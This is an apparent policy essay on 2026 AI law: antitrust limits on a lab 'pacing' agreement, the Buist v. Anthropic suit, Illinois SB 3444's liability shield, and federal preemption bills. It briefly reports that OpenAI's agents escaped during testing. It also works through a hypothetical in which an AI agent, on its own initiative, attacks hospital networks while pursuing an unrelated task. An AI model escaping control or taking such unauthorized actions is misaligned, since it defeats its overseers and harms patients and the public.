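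The central argument for pacing is that competition drives companies to release AI before they understand it, so they should compete less on speed. This is much like the engineers' argument. A defendant could try to recast the case for pacing in competitive terms, saying that customers want safe models and that a common standard gives them a better product, but the engineers could have said much the same about bridges. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and the sharing of threat information lawful under the rule of reason, but thinks the rule a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. The risk that Amodei describes is real, at least for the part of his plan that matters most to him.

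### What the companies may already do together

Much safety cooperation has nothing to do with the pace of AI development. If Anthropic discovers that criminals have a new way of getting past a model's safeguards, it can tell Google, and the two companies will compete as hard as before. They can also share accident reports or methods for detecting an attack while each still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. But once they discuss release dates, planned spending on training or the next model's abilities, they are exchanging the information that a cartel would need.

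Four legal instruments already give competitors some protection when they cooperate.

| Instrument | What it offers | Who can still win a suit | Would it cover a pact on pace? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research; single instead of triple damages after notice to the government | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs | Hardly |
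| 2014 cybersecurity statement | The agencies' view that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns | States and private plaintiffs | No |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intention to challenge a specific plan, or not to | States and private plaintiffs | Only if the department were willing |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defense against antitrust claims for companies that act within an approved agreement | Nobody, if the companies prove that they stayed within its terms | Possibly |

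The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would suit labs that wanted to run a joint safety research program. It fits a slowdown badly because its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research, and a limit on each lab's own training runs is such a restriction. The act also protects organizations that develop technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

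The Justice Department and the FTC issued the 2014 statement, which concerned information such as threat signatures and defensive measures rather than prices, output or strategic plans. A business review letter is more specific. A company describes what it proposes to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue, though it can change its mind later. In 2000, for example, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no plans to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information among energy companies.

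A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, comes closest to the waiver Amodei describes, because the executive branch can approve one without a new law. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defense, which the statute defines to include the protection of critical infrastructure. A botnet that took over the internet would plainly threaten such infrastructure. Government officials then sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency arranged such an agreement in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. But the government has mostly used these agreements to get goods made and delivered, and using one to slow an industry down would be new.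 It would also involve the government far more than Amodei asked, since he said officials need not take part in the discussions.

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins who describes the waiver in an article on safety coordination, concludes that the labs can legally do more safety work together than the debate suggests. That seems correct for research and sharing threat information. But only the Defense Production Act offers anything close to real protection for an agreement on the pace of development, and nobody has tested it for this purpose.

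### How officials and antitrust experts replied

Current and former officials of both parties were mostly unsympathetic. Ferguson talked of "moat-digging", and Khan said existing law was sufficient. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, thought the existing framework could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concrete concern. He also said the department might build on the 2014 statement. Kanter said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, agreed.

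These officials have the stronger argument about exchanging threat information. On the pace of development, they and Amodei are partly talking about different things. None of the quoted remarks shows that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down, and Kanter appears to think they shouldn't be able to, since he is wary of an exemption that would protect a cartel. That is a reason to refuse relief, but it implies that existing law prevents such an agreement.

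In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints their answers without names. One expert wanted no exemption and preferred that the government regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on. Another thought a standards organization might handle such coordination under existing law, but admitted that fear of lawsuits could discourage useful cooperation. The most common answer was that Congress should grant no exemption but that the agencies should issue guidance, ideally with prompt replies to requests for business review letters. In the printed answers, only one expert was open to an exemption, and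 that expert would have accepted guidance instead.

One contributor who favored guidance objected to the idea that existing principles can already handle a slowdown for safety. That idea invites agencies, and perhaps courts, to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The contributor preferred guidance to an exemption because an agency can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But guidance that approved a slowdown for its safety benefits would face the same objection. Guidance can clarify what the law already permits, but if the law forbids an agreement on the pace of development, an agency can only decline to enforce the law.

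Several opponents think the companies have the wrong motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks without an exemption. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that would benefit Anthropic and other established firms. But who would gain depends on the terms. A limit on only the most advanced models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, whereas a limit on everybody's rate of improvement would preserve the present ranking. Companies have abused safety standards before, as one of the Chamber's experts warned. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to vote down a standard that would have approved plastic conduit.

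An exempt agreement would also have to be verifiable, or the honest companies would slow down while the others carried on. The New Indian Express columnist compares pacing with arms control. Satellites could count the missiles that American and Soviet treaties limited, but a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators inside the companies, which is a good answer if they can see enough. Thezvi, who admires the commitment, writes that the labs have so far not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

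### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which reduces the value of a subscription, and they seek triple damages and an injunction.

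The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public, and Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' statements that day as acceptance, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's waiver request shows the companies knew the conduct was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. In keeping with *Professional Engineers*, they also argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

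The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and a court may well doubt that it binds Musk to do anything. Lehane's statement about weeks of joint work may be stronger evidence, but if that work consisted of sharing threat information, it was probably lawful. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to take shape months before September, according to Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*. To prove harm, the subscribers have to show that they received worse products than they would have otherwise, and Google's four releases in the autumn make that harder.

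Even if it fails, the suit shows why sympathetic officials can't give the labs what they want. Federal antitrust law lets anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation sue for three times the damages, without the government's consent. Guidance and business review letters cover only how an agency uses its own enforcement powers. A judge may find them persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but can also disregard them. State attorneys general can sue too. A company that joins a slowdown therefore risks triple damages even if the Justice Department has expressed support.

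The rulings reported so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge refused to let the company split off.

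### Where the request stands

By early December 2026 the companies had no waiver. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observes that Congress had passed no new AI law in the eleven weeks since the first essay. On September 29 the leading labs signed a voluntary accord on self-policing at the White House, but the government gave them no antitrust immunity for it. Officials were therefore encouraging the labs to set standards together while customers sued them for allegedly doing so. The Justice Department was considering antitrust guidance on AI safety in September, but none appears to have followed. The AI guidance it announced on December 3 instead covers how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programs, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

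Amodei has moved toward legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates the coordination step as "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI" and outlines a federal law that would include speed limits. If Congress imposed those limits, the companies would not need to agree on them, and most of the case for a waiver would disappear.

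## Bills that limit liability for catastrophic harm

Amodei wants tort liability left alone, but in the spring of 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have reduced it for the worst accidents. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced the bill on February 4. Its main provision was a liability shield, a rule that bars or narrows damages claims for a defined kind of harm. Because the shield covered only catastrophes, a developer could have owed its victims less for a large accident than for a small one.

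### What SB 3444 would have changed

Reading the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* resolves most of the conflicts between press accounts of the bill. The bill protects anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, mentions only the cost test and cites Wired's view that the bill would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A company that only builds a product on somebody else's model gets no protection, so if a bank's AI agent caused a disaster, the bank could be liable while the model's developer was not.

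The shield applies to "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model does something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Tolomia lists developing such a weapon with AI as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill's text it counts only if it leads to harm on that scale. If a terrorist made a nerve agent with a model's help and injured 40 people, the victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law.

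The second route is narrow. The hospital attack described earlier, with 120 patients injured and $1.2 billion in damage, was large enough to qualify. But if the intruder directed the attack, a human intervened meaningfully, so the shield would not apply and the negligence claims would survive. If the intruder only started an agent that chose and attacked the hospitals by itself, the shield might apply, but the developer would have to persuade a judge that its own model had done something criminal.

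Accounts also differ on what a developer must do to qualify for protection. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* describes a shield for companies that met basic transparency requirements. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, writes that developers would be protected if they had not caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. The bill requires both, as Tolomia correctly reports, so a developer that met only one condition could still be sued.

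A developer that failed to meet a condition would not automatically be liable, but would face the same tort law as before. The text doesn't specify who has the burden of proof. A court could require the developer to show that it wasn't reckless, or require the victims to show that it was. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. If victims had the burden of proof, many would probably lose.

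To meet the publication condition, a developer must publish two documents. The first is a safety protocol, a high-level summary of how the company tests for critical harms, what results would cause concern, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The second is a report summarizing the test results, published when the model comes out. The company may redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both. The bill sets no minimum standard for the precautions. For example, a developer must disclose whether it will use outside testers, but it doesn't have to use any.

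The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. A company that promised to monitor its model for misuse and then stopped a week after launch would apparently keep its protection from liability. It is less clear whether the protection would apply if a model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because the second document isn't due until release.

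Some developers could skip this paperwork. A company wouldn't need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated. A company with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's similar law would also be enough.

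### Ninety-nine victims and a hundred

Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, breaks into a hospital's network while pursuing an unrelated task and shuts down equipment. Its developer published both documents but was careless, though not reckless, in testing the agent. The shutdown seriously injures 99 patients, each with a claim worth $2 million. SB 3444 doesn't apply, so the developer owes the patients $198 million if they prove negligence.

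If the same failure injures one more patient, the harm becomes critical and the developer owes nothing to any of the hundred. The additional injury saves the developer $198 million, even though it was just as careless. The same rule applies to property damage, so owners could recover all of a $999 million loss but none of a $1 billion loss.

In court, the developer would try to find more victims and the patients' lawyers would try to show that some injuries weren't serious, the reverse of what each side usually argues. The bill doesn't define a serious injury or specify whether all hundred people must be hurt in the same incident. If the hundredth victim came forward after the other 99 had won their case, a judge would have to decide what to do about their awards.

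A rival bill, SB 3261, started from the opposite principle. In its findings, the Illinois General Assembly would have declared that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Negligence law already works roughly this way, since it expects people to take more care with dynamite than with a ladder.

Liability stops adding much deterrence once it exceeds everything a company owns. A firm worth $20 billion loses no more from a $200 billion judgment than from a $20 billion one, so forgiving the difference does little to make it careless. This is the one respectable reason to start protection where the harm is greatest, but it supports only capping damages near the value of the company, not forgiving them from the first dollar, as SB 3444 would do once the harm crossed the threshold. Even the federal cap on liability for nuclear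 accidents leaves victims a fund to claim from, and SB 3444 included no such fund.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf. According to Tolomia, she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls the testimony a notable shift for OpenAI, which had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

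Neither of these arguments supports a liability shield. The complaint about a patchwork is a good reason to let a developer reuse its European, federal or Californian paperwork, as the bill did. But a shield in one state would make the patchwork worse, because a developer's liability for the same accident would depend even more on which state's law applied. The bill's drafters built it around catastrophe, but its best-known supporter argued for it on other grounds. In the remarks reported, neither Radice nor Niedermeyer argued that AI is so dangerous that its makers need protection from lawsuits.

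Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, citing Wired, reports that Anthropic was also working privately to change or defeat the bill. Fernandez exaggerated, since developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and for harm below the bill's thresholds. But his description is fair for a developer that was merely careless and had completed the required paperwork.

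Legal scholars also criticized the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it gave near total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Transformer reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Lior objected that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in a highly dangerous activity. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which judges may well refuse to impose on AI developers. Negligence is a safer comparison, but the bill also compares badly with it.

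In May, Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate on OpenAI's behalf that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

This is hard to accept, because the bill contains very little apart from the shield. It doesn't require developers to publish a safety protocol. Publishing one is just one of the conditions for protection, so without the shield the bill would give developers no reason to publish anything. Transformer also reports that the bill's own sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The retreat may still have been sincere, and it had a practical effect, since OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a much stronger bill.

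SB 3444 never got out of committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, and on May 22 the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, where it had begun.

### The reasons for a shield

A better argument for a liability shield than OpenAI's is that one mistaken verdict over a $50 billion accident could destroy a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. Negligence law does not require a careful company to pay, but after a disaster, a jury may think the danger was obvious when it wasn't. Fear of such a verdict could keep useful models off the market.

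That fear is reasonable, but SB 3444's thresholds have little to do with it. While the bill was before the Senate, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation. A $1 billion judgment would be about 0.1 percent of that valuation. A legislature worried about ruin could cap damages at a much higher figure and let plaintiffs recover everything below it. Even a $1 billion cap would preserve most of the hospitals' $1.2 billion claim, whereas SB 3444, if it applied, would eliminate the whole claim.

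A liability shield shifts the loss from the developer to the patients and hospitals, along with their insurers, who know much less about the model and can't make it safer. Supporters can argue that developers need a shield because they can't get insurance, the usual protection against ruin. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. A flaw in one widely used model could also cause losses in thousands of places at once, which makes the risk hard to spread. Both points are plausible. If no insurer will cover a developer at any price, the state might set up a compensation fund or require the developer to delay the model, neither of which SB 3444 would have done.

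Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued that norms for AI are still too new for tort law to govern it sensibly, and that conflicting state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. He concluded that Congress should impose a moratorium on state AI rules, though the same reasoning could support a liability shield. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". The same objection applies to SB 3444, which would bar some lawsuits without putting any inspector or regulator in their place. Frazier's concern for small developers can't justify the bill, because the developers it protects have trained models on an enormous scale.

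Frazier has a point about uncertainty. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in an analysis that courts "may struggle" to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably. But the committee was analyzing AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Krell that stops a defendant from arguing that it isn't responsible because the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, among the bill's opponents. Legislators who think courts will struggle can therefore resolve the uncertainty in favor of victims as easily as in favor of developers.

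SB 3444 would also have created new uncertainties, so it would have given little predictability to companies that wanted it. Judges would have had to decide how much human involvement is "meaningful", when a model "materially enabled" a harm, and which other state laws are "substantially similar".

A recklessness standard can also reward ignorance. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on tests that would halve a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion accident. The tests would prevent $10 million of expected harm, twice what they cost, so a company that skipped them would probably be negligent. But it might not be reckless, because it could say it didn't know how serious the risk was. A company that ran the tests, saw alarming results and released the model anyway would be in more legal trouble. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but the victims would have to show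 that the ignorance was deliberate, and SB 3444 would have let the developer choose which tests to run.

The last argument for a shield is that it encourages disclosure. Companies can't easily hide test results if they lose legal protection by doing so, and the public learns about dangers before anything goes wrong. This argument would be stronger if the disclosures were demanding and the state couldn't get them by giving up less. California and New York had already passed laws requiring the largest developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks. The Daily Herald reports that governors signed both in late 2025, before Cunningham introduced his bill. Because SB 3444 accepted compliance with similar laws elsewhere, a developer could have qualified for the Illinois shield with documents it already had to produce for California.

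Illinois then got more disclosure simply by requiring it in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the law requires leading labs to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow those plans. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the audits begin in 2028 and that the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law. Private citizens can't sue for violations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so they were evidently willing to accept compulsory disclosure and outside audits.

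None of the four arguments supports SB 3444. The strongest, the fear of ruin, supports a high cap on liability with some provision for the victims.

### The RISE Act and SB 813

Two other proposals attach more sensible conditions to protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, the safety disclosure law mentioned above. Lummis's bill covers AI tools that professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve their clients. It would protect a developer from civil claims over a tool's errors if the developer published how it built and tested the model and how it intended the model to behave, and explained the tool's known limits. It would not protect a reckless developer.

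Under California's SB 813 as first conceived, the state attorney general would approve private panels of experts, and the panels would certify developers whose precautions met their standards. A certified developer could use the certificate to defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage.

| | SB 3444 | RISE Act | SB 813 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | Catastrophes above the thresholds | Errors in AI tools that professionals use for clients | Personal injury and property damage |
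| Price of protection | Publishing a protocol and a report, or an accepted substitute | Publishing information about the model and its limits | Obtaining a certificate |
| Who judges the precautions | The developer itself | The professional, when deciding whether to use the tool | A private panel |

Disclosure is more useful under the RISE Act than under SB 3444 because it reaches someone who can act on it. A radiologist who reads that a tool often misses small tumors can check its results or refuse to use it. If she relies on it anyway and harms a patient, the patient can sue her, and she probably has malpractice insurance. The patients in the hospital attack did not choose the model that hurt them, and reading the developer's safety report would not have protected them. Apart from the developer, they might have no one to sue, or only a criminal with no money.

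The RISE Act still has a drawback, since it moves liability from a company that can fix the tool to a professional who can only decide how to use it. A doctor can't check for flaws that the developer overlooked. The bill sets no minimum level of harm and doesn't depend on any warning about catastrophe. Lummis was dealing with an ordinary commercial problem, how to divide responsibility between a tool's maker and the expert who uses it.

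Of the three bills, SB 813 does the most to ensure that protected developers deserve protection, because an outside panel must approve their precautions. How well this works depends on the panels. If developers choose and pay their own certifier, a lenient panel will attract more business than a strict one, unless it stands to lose its approval when a model it certified goes badly wrong. Panels may also struggle to keep their standards current. SB 813 has stalled, but according to Transformer, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot of private verification, in which independent organizations assess AI systems.

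### Senators who want more liability

By the autumn of 2026, some prominent members of Congress wanted to impose liability instead. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that members of both parties at a Senate hearing on September 30 called for civil and criminal liability for companies whose AI agents commit cyberattacks. The next day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill to that effect, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

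MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is close to a negligence standard. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable, and federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop either the developer or the operator. Proof that an agent had attacked the hospital by itself could have helped its developer qualify for the shield under SB 3444, but could lead to criminal charges against the developer under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

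Prison is a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable care, and criminal law usually requires something worse than ordinary carelessness. The bill is also limited to hacking, so it would not help the victims of a biological attack. But Hawley directly answered companies that combine warnings with requests for relief. He told the hearing that they should not be able to describe their products as potentially out of control and still avoid responsibility for the harm. He also rejected an antitrust exemption. A week later, a House Democrat circulated draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

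## Federal rules that would replace state law

A federal bill can impose a new duty on AI companies and also give them relief from state law. Suppose one state requires developers to report serious accidents within 24 hours, another allows ten days, and the rest require nothing. Congress then requires every developer to report to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours and bars states from setting their own deadlines. This creates a new duty in most of the country, but it gives developers relief in the strictest state, where they may now take two days longer to report.

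A federal law of this kind sets a ceiling that no state may exceed. If Congress set a floor instead, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace the ten-day state deadline but leave the 24-hour one in force.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, takes three forms. Express preemption applies when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. Even without such a clause, conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with federal law. Nuclear safety is the usual example.

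The bills discussed below rely on express preemption, but the Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on it.

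The effect on victims depends mostly on which state laws Congress displaces. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are recent laws that bind only the few companies developing frontier models and mainly require disclosure. If Congress displaced all three, the patients in the hospital attack could still sue for negligence, though they might have fewer published documents to use as evidence. If Congress displaced negligence law, they would recover nothing from the developer. Displacing tort or consumer-protection law would exempt these companies from duties that every other business still has.

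A preemption clause can bar tort claims without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had burst in his artery. Congress had barred states from imposing "requirements" on medical devices that differed from federal ones. The Supreme Court held that negligence law imposes requirements too, so the patient could not sue over a design that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law for a worker's exposure to plutonium.

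Bills often include a savings clause listing the state laws that survive, but this protection is incomplete. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a car with no driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal agency deliberately gave AI developers a choice of safeguards, a developer could try the same defense.

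### OpenAI's request in March 2025

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2025), sent the White House science office proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. Under these proposals, AI companies would cooperate with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", telling it about risks and capabilities through a single office at the Commerce Department. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models.

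Most of the state law Lehane wanted to displace did not yet exist, so he was largely seeking protection from future duties. He complained of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and his one named example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the previous September.

The words "liability protections including preemption" are more troubling, because "including" implies other protections too. Lehane also objected to the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create, without saying which ones or making an exception for negligence claims. The request could be read as covering only statutes about frontier models, or broadly enough to include the hospital patients' lawsuit.

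Lehane argued that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and would benefit if American companies alone had to obey a patchwork of state laws. The letter mentions cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons as dangers the government should help companies manage, not as reasons to replace state law.

OpenAI had wanted to escape state laws but has since changed its approach. According to Fatima Faisal Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company published a blueprint in June 2026 for what it called "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws.

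### The White House framework

Congress had already tried to block state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. The White House renewed the effort on March 20, 2026, with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress that has no legal force.

The framework contains some new duties, mostly to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework would not require developers to prevent a catastrophe. Congress would make sure the national security agencies had enough expertise to understand frontier models, but it would not create a new body to write rules for AI.

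The White House proposes that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". This would displace state laws on frontier AI and leave nothing comparable in their place. The White House cites national competitiveness, foreign policy and security, and the aim of "global AI dominance", so this proposal doesn't rest on warnings of catastrophe either.

The framework would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including fraud and consumer protection laws. But it also recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In the hospital attack an intruder used the model, so the developer would argue that the patients' lawsuit was about a third party's crime. The patients would answer that damages compensate a victim and do not penalize anyone, and that negligence is a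 law of general applicability. The patients have the better reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the statute that damages claims survive.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. Later that year, Amodei said Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws but that "we can't wait for Congress to act", and the company supported SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

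On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models. Anthropic gave catastrophe as the reason for new rules. Its June framework, the basis for the draft, called for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

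In exchange, the draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that it also preserves state common law on liability (reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If so, the hospital patients would keep their whole claim. Of the three proposals, this draft is the one that rests on a warning of catastrophe, and its sponsor promised most plainly to keep damages claims.

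Besides awarding damages, a state court can use general state law to order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous, but the draft appears to take that power away where the danger is a catastrophe. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, includes comments from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who pointed to a provision apparently meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model. The nonprofits suing five companies in California are already seeking a court order of this kind, and eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The provision could defeat requests like these in state courts, which would give AI companies relief from law that applies to everyone.

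Only a federal judge could then halt a model on these grounds, and only if the Commerce Department asked. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This threshold governs blocking a model, and the testing and disclosure duties would apply whether or not a model met it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the government could not regulate a model that posed a smaller risk.

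Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can halt a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days by final order | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
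| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They certify themselves |
| Power to update the standards | Commerce can write rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws on frontier disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Displaced | Displaced |
| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not specifically barred | Barred |

Under Anthropic's version, the judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the judge would not also have to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

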